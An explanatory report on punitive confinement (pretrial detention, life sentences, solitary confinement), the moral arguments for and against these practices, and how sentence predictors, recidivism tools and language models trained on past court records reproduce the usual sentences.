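# Punitive Confinement Norms in AI Used in Criminal Justice

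## Confinement as punishment and the AI systems used to decide on it

Confinement means holding a person in custody, whether before trial, as a sentence, or in isolation inside a prison. Most legal systems rely on it as their main response to serious crime. The world's prisons hold about 11.7 million people on any given day, according to Penal Reform International's *Global Prison Trends 2026* (2026). Statutes only partly determine who is confined, for how long and under what conditions. The rest depends on penal norms, which are the expectations that judges, prosecutors, parole boards and prison staff share about what a given offence or risk calls for.

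Many of these officials now consult software fitted to records of earlier cases. Such software can pass on a norm, such as the usual prison term for robbery, even if nobody decided to include it. People still disagree about whether the present norms are morally wrong.

### Three practices and how many people they affect

Pretrial detention is custody of a person whom the state has charged but not convicted. In law it is not a punishment. Courts justify it by the risk that the defendant will miss the trial or commit a crime in the meantime, but many defendants stay in jail because they cannot afford bail, the money a court may demand as security for their return. In *World Pre-trial/Remand Imprisonment List*, Fair and Walmsley put the world total at well over three million, or 32% of all prisoners, using the latest information at the start of October 2025. Their count also includes people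 who have been convicted but have not yet received a final sentence. The number has grown by nearly 39% since about 2000, a little faster than the world's population.

US local jails held 450,700 unconvicted people at midyear 2024, or 68% of everyone in them, according to the official count, *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026). *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026) gives a total of 465,000, starting from a lower jail figure of 426,000 and adding people in federal, youth and tribal custody. Both figures are snapshots. Zeng also counts 7.9 million jail admissions in a year, with an average stay of 31 days, so far more people pass through jail than are held on any one day.

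Life sentences are harder to count because the word "life" covers several things. A formal life sentence is one that the court calls life, with or without the possibility of parole, which is release at a board's discretion before the sentence ends. A de facto life sentence is a fixed term so long that the prisoner has little or no prospect of release; the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Alternatives to the Death Penalty* (2026) gives 99 years as an example. American researchers use "virtual life" for terms of 50 years or more. The Sentencing Project's *A Matter of Life* (2025) includes the case of Frederick Page, who received 42½ to 102 years, rather than a formal life sentence, in Philadelphia in 1989 for a series of burglaries.

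The latest worldwide estimate, which Penal Reform International repeats with a warning about its age, is that around half a million people were serving formal life sentences in 2014. In countries that publish figures, the numbers have mostly risen. India's, for example, rose from 31,632 in 2000 to 75,040 in 2023. Appleton and van Zyl Smit found in *Challenging life imprisonment* that the law provides for life imprisonment in 183 of 216 countries and territories.

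American data are much better. The Sentencing Project counted 194,803 people serving life sentences in 2024, including virtual life, which is about one in six US prisoners. More than 56,000 of them had no possibility of parole. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, gives more than 97,000 for life with parole and at least 41,000 for virtual life. Homicide accounts for 59% of the total and nonviolent offences for 3%. In a press release, The Sentencing Project (2025) put the US share of people serving life worldwide at 40%, but this figure is rough because there is no current world total. None of these counts include people serving fixed terms of twenty or thirty years, and there is no agreed point at which a fixed term becomes "long".

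Solitary confinement is isolation for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. Under the UN's standard minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, known as the Mandela Rules, it is prolonged when it lasts more than 15 days in a row. No authoritative world total seems to exist. Solitary Watch's *Calculating Torture* (2023) put the number of people in solitary confinement in US prisons and jails on a given day at more than 122,000. Its *New Report Finds More Than 122,000 People in Solitary Confinement* gives the exact figure as 122,840, or 6.08% of everyone in those institutions.

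A second American count is less than half as large. Yale's Liman Center and an association of prison directors estimated that between 41,000 and 48,000 people were in isolation in July 2021, as Reason (2022) reported. The gap is largely due to what each group counted. The Yale survey left out local jails and isolation of less than 15 days, whereas Solitary Watch included people who had spent a single day in isolation. The larger figure is also older, dating from mid-2019 according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. Neither count includes immigration detention, where the use of solitary confinement rose in 2025, according to research covered in Axios' *Immigrants nationwide placed in solitary confinement for weeks, report says* (2025).

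### What the punishment is for

Lawyers and philosophers usually give four purposes for punishment, and the four can pull a sentence in quite different directions. Suppose a man of 22 breaks into an empty house and steals jewellery worth $3,000. He has two earlier convictions for theft, and he steals to pay for drugs. (The terms that follow are invented for illustration. Real ones vary a great deal from country to country.)

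Retribution means punishing offenders because they deserve it, and as much as they deserve. A retributive judge sentencing an addicted burglar would look back at the harm he did and how much he is to blame. He violated someone's home but hurt nobody, and his addiction perhaps makes him a little less culpable. If he deserves one year, the sentence should be no longer and no shorter, however likely he is to steal again.

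Deterrence aims to discourage crime, by this man or by other people, through fear of the penalty. To set the length of a sentence for this purpose, a judge also needs a belief about how burglars in general behave, so two judges who both aim to deter can reach different sentences. If police solve few burglaries, two years might seem necessary to make up for the low odds of getting caught. But a judge who thinks that burglars respond to the chance of arrest, and hardly at all to the length of the term, would see little point in more than a few months.

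Incapacitation prevents crime by keeping a person where he cannot commit it against the public. The sentence therefore depends on a forecast of whether he would offend again. A judge might give five years to a young man who is likely to go on burgling until his late twenties, but spare prison for a 60-year-old who committed the same crime.

Rehabilitation is meant to change the offender so that he stops committing crimes. If that is the aim, the obvious sentence is residential drug treatment instead of prison, or nine months in prison if only prisons offer the programme.

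Courts mix these purposes, often without saying how, and the data contain only the total sentence. A two-year term in a court file could reflect deterrence alone or a compromise between desert and dangerousness. The purposes also don't apply equally to all three practices. Retribution cannot justify pretrial detention, because the defendant has not yet been convicted, and the usual grounds for it are much closer to incapacitation. Prison staff mostly impose solitary confinement on grounds of order, safety or internal discipline, often without a judge's involvement.

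### Three kinds of system

A *sentence predictor* uses the recorded features of a case, such as the charge, the facts the court found and the defendant's earlier convictions, to predict the sentence that courts would usually give. A judge or prosecutor might use the result to check whether a proposed term is out of line with similar cases. Similar systems exist for bail. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) cites work in India that adapted language models to predict whether a court will grant it.

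A *language model*, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system trained on large amounts of text. It takes whatever the user types or uploads, which could be a whole case file, and produces more text, such as a summary, a draft ruling, or a proposed criminal sentence with reasons. The reader can be anyone, from a judge to a defendant trying to predict the outcome of his case.

A *recidivism tool* uses a few facts about a person, typically age, current charges and criminal history, to estimate the probability that they will be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss a court date. It usually reports the estimate as a score or a band such as "high risk". Judges read the result when they decide on bail or a sentence, and parole boards read it when they decide on release.

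Most recidivism tools are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and found that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use before trial, is a weighted checklist of nine factors. COMPAS, a commercial product whose maker publishes little about how it works, seems to behave much like a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed machine-learning system, which belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board.

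Even a tool that uses simple arithmetic depends on value judgments. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, the score at which a person is treated differently, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state explicitly that statistics cannot make that choice. A lower cut-off misses fewer people who go on to offend but flags more who would not have. Somebody also has to choose the label, the recorded outcome that the tool learns to predict. Sawyer and colleagues note that for people convicted of violent offences, the recidivism rate is 48 percentage points higher when recidivism is defined as rearrest rather than as a new prison term. A tool built to predict rearrest will therefore make the same people look far more dangerous than one built to predict a new prison term.

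Sometimes the label is missing. Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases to train models to predict who would fail to appear. Jailed defendants nearly always appear because the jail brings them to court, so the records don't show whether they would have appeared if free. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of filling this gap. One assumed that every detained defendant would have come to court. Another assumed that none would have, which amounts to trusting the judges' decisions to detain them. No data can confirm either assumption, yet the choice of method changed the models' forecasts, in some respects more than the choice of model did. Data preparation can therefore build deference to past detention decisions into a tool.

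### Where AI enters a case in 2026

The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* reports that AI had spread to almost every stage of the justice system by November 2026. Police use facial recognition to find suspects, and courts use AI to summarise documents. Judges may have a recidivism score at bail hearings, and recidivism tools are also used at sentencing and parole. In Canada, the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* (2026) similarly lists policing, investigations, evidence, courts and decision-making as areas that the technology is changing.

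Prisons use AI in more varied ways. Authorities in the Chinese province of Fujian have reported using it to predict prisoners' behaviour and plan how to control them, according to Penal Reform International. Peru has installed a €4 million AI-powered control centre in a remote high-security prison that holds fewer than 200 people. Several American state systems offer prisoners an AI therapy assistant on a tablet, and Michigan is piloting AI in prison classification, which sorts prisoners by security level. Not all of these uses affect how long prisoners stay or in what conditions. Software that helps decide who goes to a stricter wing directly involves penal norms, whereas a therapy chatbot reflects them only faintly, if at all.

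Recidivism tools are widely used, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that they have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges so often override them. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges the Public Safety Assessment's scores made little difference to who was detained. This evidence is decent, but nearly all of it is American, and it concerns scores. It leaves open how a judge would respond to a language model that gives a fluent paragraph of reasons along with a number.

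### Predicting, applying and endorsing a norm

Suppose the courts of some state usually give ten years in prison for armed robbery. An AI system can reflect that norm in three ways. It can *predict* the norm, stating that a court will give ten years. It can *apply* the norm, recommending ten years when asked for a sentence. Or it can *endorse* the norm, judging that ten years is the right punishment.

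People often predict or apply a punishment without endorsing it. A defence lawyer may tell her client to expect ten years while thinking that four would be plenty. A judge bound by a mandatory minimum may impose the ten years and say from the bench that the law is unjust. It would be a mistake to read the lawyer's forecast as her opinion of the right sentence, and it is easy to make the same mistake with an AI system.

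Prediction, application and endorsement each need a separate test. Prediction is the easiest to check, because researchers can compare the output with what courts did. To test application, a researcher has to give the system a case to sentence and see what it recommends. To test endorsement, the researcher has to ask directly whether the sentence is right, preferably in several wordings, since a language model's answer can change with the phrasing. Even a consistent answer shows only what the model will assert, and it is much harder to tell whether there is any conviction behind it.

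A sentence predictor only predicts sentences, and an official who adopts its output as the sentence is the one applying the norm. A recidivism tool forecasts an event such as rearrest, not a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation separates this forecast from the judge's decision, in which the judge may also consider deterrence or retribution. The norm about confinement is in the rule or habit that connects the forecast to the decision, such as a practice of refusing parole above a certain score.

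Language models are hard to classify because one model can predict a sentence, recommend one, and give an opinion on what is fair, sometimes within a single conversation. It might predict ten years, recommend seven when told to act as the judge, and call both excessive when asked for its view. Recording only the recommendation would not support conclusions about the model's predictions or opinions.

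## Whether present confinement practices are a moral error

How much it matters that an AI system applies a penal norm depends on whether the norm is bad. Many philosophers and reformers think some present norms are very bad, and that later generations will wonder how anyone tolerated them. Others think justice requires long sentences for grave crimes. It helps to consider solitary confinement, long sentences and pretrial detention separately, since a decisive argument against one may barely apply to another.

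### Appiah's three signs

In a 2010 Washington Post essay, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah tried to work out which present practices our descendants will condemn. The Capital Times ran a slightly shorter version as *How the Future Will Judge Our Moral Failings* (2010). Appiah drew on slavery and other abandoned customs to identify three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders rarely offer moral counterarguments, and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity. Third, its supporters practise what he calls strategic ignorance. They avoid facts that would make them face what they are part of, much as people who wore slave-grown cotton avoided thinking about the slaves.

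Appiah put the American prison system first on his list of four candidates and thought it showed all three signs. He is clearly right that people have heard the arguments against it. In 1764 the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria complained about long waits in custody before trial, and in 1842 Charles Dickens was appalled by the isolation cells he saw in Philadelphia. Strategic ignorance is also easy to find. *Not Justice* (Maring, 2023) describes how American prison officials restrict which researchers may enter and what they may study. According to Inquest's *The Endless Punishment*, no official body counts the people in solitary confinement across all the types of institution that use it.

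The second sign fits less well. Appiah claims that people who defend the *conditions* of incarceration usually cite costs or administrative difficulties. That is plausible for overcrowding and solitary confinement. Wolfendale (2020) points out in *Prison as a Torturous Institution* that prison administrators give isolation cells names like "Intensive Management Unit" and defend them as tools of control. But people who defend a long sentence for murder give a moral reason, which is that the murderer deserves it. Pretrial detention falls in between. Its defenders mostly cite necessity, but protecting the public from a violent defendant is surely a moral reason too.

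In an interview that September, Appiah, in *We Should Be Ashamed of Our Prisons*, again aimed mainly at conditions: "You are not sentenced to AIDS, you are not sentenced to rape". Someone could accept this completely and still favour thirty years for murder, served in a safe and clean prison. (Appiah also got a number wrong. He wrote that roughly 3% of American adults were incarcerated, but the 2.3 million people then in prisons and jails were about 1%. The 3% is closer to the share under any kind of correctional supervision, including probation.)

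The three signs may not be reliable in general. Appiah grants at the start of his original essay, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, that people at the time could not easily tell movements like abolition from movements like Prohibition, which now seems misguided. An American applying the signs in 1910 might well have concluded that future generations would condemn drinking. Temperance campaigners had been making their case for decades, drinkers appealed to custom and human nature, and few drinkers cared to look closely at the families of drunks.

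People can also easily turn the test on whatever they already oppose. National Right to Life News' *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2023) uses the signs to add abortion to the list, and predicts its overthrow with complete confidence. Road traffic, which kills more than a million people a year, also shows the signs. Everybody has heard about the deaths, the usual defence is necessity, and drivers try not to think about the danger. Our descendants may condemn cars too, but it seems at least as likely that they will think the danger was worth it until something safer came along.

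The signs can also miss real wrongs. Slaveholders in the American South did offer moral arguments. Senator John C. Calhoun called slavery "a positive good" in 1837, and ministers used the Bible to defend it. If the second sign is read strictly, slavery would not show it, even though Appiah uses slavery to illustrate it. A wrong that nobody had yet argued against would not show the first sign.

First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* suggests that horror at slavery has grown while enthusiasm for Prohibition has died because slavery, like lynching, involved denying the human worth of a group of people, and drinking did not. This bears on prisons because critics such as Wolfendale argue that American prisons deny the human worth of prisoners, above all Black prisoners. A defender of punishment would answer that courts convict people for what they did, and that holding them responsible is a way of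 respecting them. The two descriptions could be true of different prisons, or of different prisoners in the same one.

Appiah drew the signs from practices that were later abandoned, without checking how many surviving practices also show them, so nobody knows how often the test gives a false alarm. Even a perfect prediction that later generations will condemn a practice would not prove it wrong, because they can be mistaken too. The three signs seem to be little more than a decent reason to examine a practice more closely.

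### The comparison with flogging

Suppose a court offers a convicted man a choice between five years in prison and ten strokes of the cane. Many people who imagine themselves in his place would choose the cane. Yet most of them also think caning is too cruel for a civilised country and that five years in prison is a normal sentence.

The criminologist Graeme Newman defended corporal punishment as an alternative to prison in the early 1980s. Peter Moskos, a sociologist and former Baltimore policeman, brought the comparison to a wider public with his book *In Defense of Flogging*. In a Harper's Magazine interview about the book, also titled *In Defense of Flogging* (2011), he proposed letting convicts choose to swap six months of prison for one lash. He does not seem to have wanted this to happen, since he called the book "quaintly retro" and an argument for abolishing prison, and admitted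 that deep down he would not want to see anyone flogged. A later article, Moskos (2014), mentions that he put the question to an audience at the "Festival of Dangerous Ideas" in Sydney, where two-thirds voted for flogging and a third preferred prison. The festival audience was not a random sample.

Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes at length from an interview the philosopher Will MacAskill gave to the journalist Ezra Klein. MacAskill compares twenty lashes with four years in jail, away from partner, children and work. He would choose the lashes, and infers that the jail term does more harm. He thinks we fail to notice this because the harm of prison is less visible and less visceral. He finds it very plausible that people will come to regard today's prison system with "utter abhorrence".

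Comparing prison with caning can support opposite conclusions. If prison is worse than caning, and caning is unacceptable, then prison is unacceptable. But if prison is acceptable, and caning is no worse, then caning is acceptable too. In *Judicial Corporal Punishment*, Moen (2020) takes the second route and cautiously defends caning as Singapore does it, with a limit of 24 strokes and a doctor present. For readers who would prefer prison, he keeps subtracting lashes and adding years until they change their minds, as nearly everyone eventually will. The comparison therefore shows that long confinement is a very severe penalty, but it cannot settle whether to abolish prison terms or bring back caning.

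The best reply is that harm and cruelty are different. Lenta, in an essay also called *Judicial Corporal Punishment*, argues that flogging degrades people in a way that prison need not. Intense pain overwhelms a person's ability to think and control himself, and reduces him to a terrified animal in front of others. Years in a decent prison may harm him more, but he can still reason, talk and keep some dignity. Lenta borrows a comparison with military conscripts, who live under strict rules and orders without being degraded. If actual prisons are degrading, the remedy is to improve them. On this view, a person can sensibly prefer ten lashes to five years in prison and still think that the state should not whip anyone.

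The offender's consent weakens this reply but does not defeat it. Lenta accepts that an offender who freely chose caning might waive his right against degradation, so that the state would not wrong him. The state would still have to show that caning is the better policy, and caning does not keep dangerous offenders away from their victims. Moskos agrees about dangerous offenders, and would keep murderers, serial rapists and terrorists locked up because we have reason to fear them.

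Moen answers the point about dignity by arguing that prison also degrades people, for years, through strip searches, surveillance and constant control. How convincing this is depends on the prison. Maring doubts that reform can go far enough, since prisons are bureaucracies whose staff work largely unobserved and whose inmates cannot get away from their abusers. He cites a survey of 14 prisons in one American state that found a fifth of prisoners had suffered physical violence within six months. Maring concludes that imprisonment wrongs people even when it is the best option available, though he accepts that something like a prison is the only way to isolate people whom society cannot currently trust. In a country with violent prisons, Lenta's reply is therefore a defence of prisons that mostly don't exist yet.

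### Solitary confinement

Researchers cannot randomly assign prisoners to isolation, so they compare people who were isolated with people who were not. These two groups differ from the start. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, combined five studies and found that the odds of being sent to isolation as a punishment were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder as for those without. If isolated prisoners are more distressed, some of that distress was there before they were isolated.

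*Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies that compared prisoners who had been exposed to isolation with the ordinary prison population. In the five studies with data suitable for pooling, which covered 4,517 people, the isolated prisoners scored 0.45 standard deviations worse on symptom scales (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner was doing worse than about two-thirds of the comparison group. The average effect is moderate, larger than one would expect if isolation were harmless but smaller than the phrase "destroys the mind" suggests.

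Averages may hide the worst outcomes. The strongest study in the review, which covered 229,274 people released from prison, found that those who had been in isolation died by suicide within a year at 1.78 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for age, prior convictions, mental health treatment and several other factors. A Danish study found that people who had been in isolation died from unnatural causes at 2.34 times the rate of others within five years of release, but it did not control for mental health. A study of 134,188 people in New York City's jails, rated high quality by Giguère and colleagues, found that punitive isolation was the strongest predictor of self-harm and was associated with about ten times the odds. That figure is hard to interpret because some prisoners who were going to hurt themselves anyway probably ended up in isolation, and some may have hurt themselves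 to get out.

Researchers in Denmark compared 4,120 prisoners punished with isolation against 12,483 who had received a fine, a warning or some other sanction. The isolated group was more likely to need mental health care in the following three years. Both groups had broken prison rules, so misbehaviour alone cannot explain the difference.

Some researchers found much less harm than they expected. In the best-known report, researchers in Colorado predicted that isolated prisoners would deteriorate, but repeated tests over a year showed that they mostly did not. In Canada, Zinger and Wichmann followed prisoners for up to two months. The isolated prisoners were more anxious than the others, but both groups improved at a similar rate. An earlier synthesis of research on administrative segregation, which prisons use for management rather than punishment, found effects on anxiety and general health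 but none on mood, psychosis or self-harm.

Luigi and colleagues object that the earlier synthesis drew between 48% and 67% of its psychological effect sizes from the Colorado report alone. In Colorado, both groups had spent time in disciplinary isolation around the start of the study, which blurs the comparison. Luigi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using only the first three months of data. The Canadian study did not control for other differences between the groups, and its results over two months are weak evidence about the effects of two years. The less alarming findings don't cancel the others, but they make it hard to claim that isolation devastates nearly everyone who experiences it. The evidence also does little to separate the effects of short and prolonged stays, and none of these studies shows a sudden change on the sixteenth day.

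Wolfendale argues that isolation is torture. The usual definitions require a torturer who means to cause severe suffering, but she defines torture by what the victim experiences, which is complete vulnerability to extreme suffering, under someone else's domination, in a setting that expresses and reinforces the victim's exclusion from equal moral concern. No individual has to intend the suffering, just as, in her model of institutional racism, a lending rule can disadvantage Black families even if none of the clerks who apply it are prejudiced.

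She then argues that solitary confinement meets the definition. Isolated prisoners depend on guards for everything and cannot reach anyone who might help. Many lose their sense of what is real, since people normally check their perceptions against those of others. Calling these prisoners the "worst of the worst" also conveys to everyone, including them, that they do not count. One objection is that this definition would also count severe poverty as torture. Wolfendale partly accepts that. She thinks most poverty does not qualify, but poverty that causes extreme suffering through domination and exclusion should.

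The argument depends heavily on the claim that isolation causes "extreme suffering". Testimony from people who spent years in isolation supports this claim, but an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations does not show that most isolated prisoners suffer so badly. Wolfendale can fairly reply that torture remains torture when a victim copes well. Her argument seems strongest for long stays and for people who are already mentally ill, but it seems strained when applied to a calm week in a single cell. A punishment can be wrong without being torture, so critics of isolation don't need to show that it is torture.

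Officials do defend isolation, so Wolfendale's claim that "no reputable academic or politician seriously defends these practices" is too strong. Modern American solitary confinement grew out of a lockdown that began in 1983 at a federal prison in Marion, Illinois, after prisoners killed two guards. The officials' best argument is that other inmates and staff have a right not to be killed, so a prison that holds a man who has murdered there must keep him away from potential victims. This justifies separation but not isolation, because staff can keep a violent prisoner away from others and still give him visits, conversation and something to do. Luigi and colleagues also found little evidence that isolation makes prisons safer, and report that it costs more than twice as much as ordinary housing.

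Inquest reports that American state legislators introduced about 500 bills on solitary confinement in the five years to 2023, and that nearly a hundred have become law since 2018, though most are narrow. The case against prolonged isolation is strong enough that anyone defending it needs a specific reason for each prisoner and each extra week.

### Long sentences for violent crime

Retributivists have a more direct answer to the critics. If a man spends months planning the murder of his former wife and then kills her, he takes all the years she had left. A court that sends him home after three years tells her family that her life was worth about as much as a stolen lorry. Retributivists think this would be unjust even if he never hurt anyone again, and they don't need statistics on deterrence to say so. Retributivism also protects offenders, because it forbids imprisoning a petty thief for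 ten years just to frighten others.

Retributivism gives good support to severe penalties for grave crimes, but much less to the particular prison terms that American courts impose. Most people agree that murder deserves more punishment than robbery, and robbery more than shoplifting, but that ranking is compatible with either fifteen or fifty years for murder. Norway's ordinary maximum for murder is 21 years, although courts can extend custody for people who remain dangerous, and it would be odd to say that Norwegians don't take murder seriously. Lenta similarly argues that desert does not single out any one kind of punishment as the only fitting response to a crime.

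The case for incapacitation also rests on safety, and economists have tried to measure how much crime it prevents. This is difficult because crime and imprisonment influence each other. Moskos points out that American crime rose from 1970 to 1991 while prisons took in a million more people, then fell while they took in another million. This is weak evidence because crime might have risen even faster without the first million. In 1996, Steven Levitt avoided the problem by studying states where lawsuits over crowding had slowed prison growth for reasons unrelated to crime. He estimated that each reduction of one prisoner led to about fifteen more crimes a year, including unreported ones. Researchers also studied Italy, where crime rose almost immediately after a collective pardon released about a third of the country's prisoners in 2006.

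These studies are strong evidence that prison prevents crime, but the benefit of each additional prisoner shrinks as the prison population grows, because courts lock up the most active offenders first. Rucker Johnson and Steven Raphael found that an additional American prisoner prevented far less crime in the 1990s and early 2000s than in the 1980s. Cato Unbound's *An Excerpt from Race, Incarceration, and American Values* (2009) summarises the view of the sociologist Bruce Western, who accepts that mass imprisonment reduced crime modestly but doubts that this justified the harm to prisoners and families and the public expense. Most of this research concerns the number of people in prison, so it provides less evidence about the effect of keeping one person there for a thirtieth year.

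The later years of a long sentence probably prevent less crime than the early ones, because offending typically peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then declines. The US Sentencing Commission followed people for eight years after their release from federal custody. Police rearrested 67.6% of those who were under 21 at release, but 13.4% of those who were 65 or older. If a court sentences a violent man of 22 to forty years, the first ten may prevent several serious crimes, but the last ten keep him in prison from 52 to 62, when he would probably have stopped offending anyway. Some men remain dangerous at 60, which is a reason to reassess each prisoner later rather than assume at sentencing that all of them will.

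Longer terms also deter less than one might hope. Moen notes that people who commit crimes tend to care less than others about the distant future, and the fourth year of a four-year term is always at least three years away. The US National Research Council concluded in 2014 that lengthening already long sentences has a modest deterrent effect at best. The likelihood of getting caught seems to matter more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok did find, however, that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened a third conviction with 25 years to life, cut felony arrests by about 17 to 20% among people who already had two strikes. This effect was real but limited, given the huge increase in the penalty.

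These figures leave out the claims of victims. A woman whose attacker is in prison can walk home without watching for him, and a family may reasonably want the court to treat its loss as serious. But victims differ in what they want. In a 2016 survey by the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which campaigns for shorter sentences, about six in ten American crime victims preferred shorter terms with more spending on prevention and rehabilitation. Many respondents had suffered less serious crimes, so the result may not hold for murder victims' families.

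The wider public leans towards severity. In a Gallup poll in late 2023, 58% of Americans said that the justice system was not tough enough on crime. In a democracy, this is a good reason not to let a few philosophers or software designers quietly rewrite the sentencing scale, but it is weaker evidence that the scale is right. Maring cites research suggesting that politicians help create the demand for harsh punishment that they then satisfy.

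Long confinement for serious violence is easier to defend than prolonged isolation. Desert and safety both justify the first decade or so. The case for later decades rests mostly on desert, which doesn't determine when confinement should end.

### Pretrial detention

Desert cannot justify pretrial detention, so the case for it rests on the risk that the defendant will flee, threaten witnesses or hurt someone. In 1987 the US Supreme Court accepted danger to the public as a ground for detention, reasoning that such detention is regulation rather than punishment. Defendants held in the same jails as convicted people may see little difference between the two.

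There is a good philosophical objection to detaining people for dangerousness alone. Imagine two men who each have a one in five chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months. Police have charged the first with an offence and have no grounds to charge the second. Few people think the state may lock up the second man, so it needs a reason to lock up the first. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that the charge by itself is not such a reason, and that the state may detain a defendant for dangerousness only if it could also detain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge.

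Defenders can answer that once a defendant is charged on solid evidence, he owes the court his appearance, and the court has to protect its witnesses and its ability to hold a trial. That is a good reason to detain a man who has already threatened a witness. It is a weak reason to detain someone only because he scores high on a list of risk factors, and no reason to keep someone in jail because he cannot raise $500.

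Detention can also affect the verdict. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases had gone, more or less by chance, to stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention made conviction more likely, mostly because detained defendants pleaded guilty more often. A person who can go home today by pleading guilty, or wait months in jail for a trial, has a strong reason to plead guilty whether or not he committed the crime. Some of the detained defendants who pleaded guilty, though, may have been guilty and merely lost the chance to bargain.

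## How systems trained on past cases learn the usual sentence

Court records show the sentence imposed, such as ten years for robbery, whether or not people agree that it was just. A sentence predictor uses these records to forecast the sentence in a new case. Much of the research on these systems uses Chinese data, partly because China's Supreme People's Court has published a huge number of judgments. One widely used dataset, CAIL2018, draws on more than 2.6 million criminal cases.

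### From a case file to a number of months

One of the easiest predictors to follow is a formula that copies the steps a Chinese judge takes. Jin, Zheng and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability*, designed it for a single crime, intentional bodily harm. Leaving out some detail, it works like this:

months = (starting point + additions for further victims) × first adjustments × remaining adjustments

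The formula takes its starting point from the law and adds to it according to how many people the defendant hurt and how badly. It then adjusts the result, first for the circumstances that take priority under Chinese law and then for the others the law lists. If the final figure falls outside the legal range for the offence, the formula moves it to the nearest limit.

Suppose a man joined a fight in which two people suffered minor injuries. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The starting point is 12 months, and the second victim adds 6, for a total of 18. His lesser part in the fight takes off 20%, leaving 14.4. His earlier conviction adds 20% and his confession takes off 10%, so the last factor is 1.1 and the formula gives about 16 months.

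The law fixes the starting point and the limits, but the program has to work out from the records how much a confession or a second victim changes the sentence. It starts with every weight at zero and goes through the cases in the order the courts decided them. For each case, it calculates a term and compares it with the one the court gave. If the man in the example got 20 months, the formula was about four months short, so the program changes the weights a little in the direction that would have made his term longer. A bigger gap leads to a bigger change. The program also repeats a fraction of its previous change, a technique called momentum, which helps the weights settle faster and more smoothly. After enough cases, the formula roughly reproduces the sentences courts usually give.

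Nobody in this process needs to decide whether 20 months was the right sentence. If judges become harsher, the formula's predictions will be too short, and the program will raise the weights until the predictions catch up. Jin and colleagues wanted it to follow such changes because sentencing guidelines are revised from time to time. A model fitted once to a fixed archive would keep reflecting the old sentences after a reform.

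The "usual" sentence a model learns depends partly on how its programmers choose to measure the gap between its predictions and the sentences judges gave. If four judges gave 4, 6, 8 and 14 years in cases that look identical on paper, a model that minimises the squared gap will predict the mean, 8 years. A model that minimises the unsquared gap could predict anything from 6 to 8 years, and that range would be the same if the harshest judge had given 40 years instead of 14. Squaring makes large gaps count for much more, so a few very severe judges can lengthen the predicted sentence for everyone. Programmers often choose the squared gap because it makes the mathematics easier.

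Jin and colleagues measure accuracy by the average relative error. If the court gave 20 months and the formula predicted 16, the formula was off by a fifth and scores 80% on that case. They also derive an upper limit on the accuracy of any such predictor, since part of every sentence depends on things the records leave out. They treat this part as noise, whether it came from a judge's bad mood or from a good reason for mercy. Their formula got fairly close to the limit on real cases.

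A newer approach replaces the formula with a language model that looks up the law before it answers. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Deng, who defrauded someone in Hunan province of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. Chinese law punishes fraud involving a "large" amount with up to three years in prison, and a "huge" amount with three to ten. The statute doesn't define "huge", but 50,000 yuan qualifies under a notice from Hunan's high court. Deng had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, so the court gave him three years, the bottom of the higher range. A model that had only the statute could easily predict the wrong sentence.

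In training, the model writes out its reasoning, searches statutes, guidelines, law books and earlier cases, and proposes a term. The training program sorts this term into one of ten bands, such as six to nine months, and gives the model a reward of 1 if the court's sentence is in the same band and 0 otherwise. A second language model grades how well the first one picked out the relevant facts, such as the sum of money or the confession. The program adds this grade to the reward, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn high rewards. Neither score measures whether anyone deserves the recommended sentence.

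Predicting sentences is still difficult. On the main dataset of 82,138 cases, older text classifiers chose the correct sentence band out of ten about 42% of the time. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored 38% without special training, and a small model from the same series scored 11%, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues improved on earlier methods, which they call unsatisfactory. But a predictor can get many individual cases wrong and still match the courts' general severity, because terms that are too long or too short cancel out in the average.

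### Putting life imprisonment and execution on the same scale

A model that outputs sentences in months needs some way to handle penalties that can't be expressed that way. Chen and colleagues removed every case that ended in death, life imprisonment or no prison term. The resulting model can't recommend execution, but its training data also has no cases in which the court decided against prison, and whether to imprison may be the most important decision in a first-time thief's case.

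The other option is to choose a number. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to act as Chinese judges and counted life imprisonment as 400 months and immediate execution as 600. The figure for life is at least sensibly higher than the longest fixed term in China, which is 25 years (300 months) even for several crimes together.

With life counted as 400 months and execution as 600, wrongly recommending execution can count as a smaller mistake than recommending 15 years. If the court gave life, a model that recommended execution would be off by 200 months, while one that recommended 15 years, or 180 months, would be off by 220. If execution counted as 700 months, it would be the larger mistake. Court records can't show which number is right, because no number of months in prison obviously equals death.

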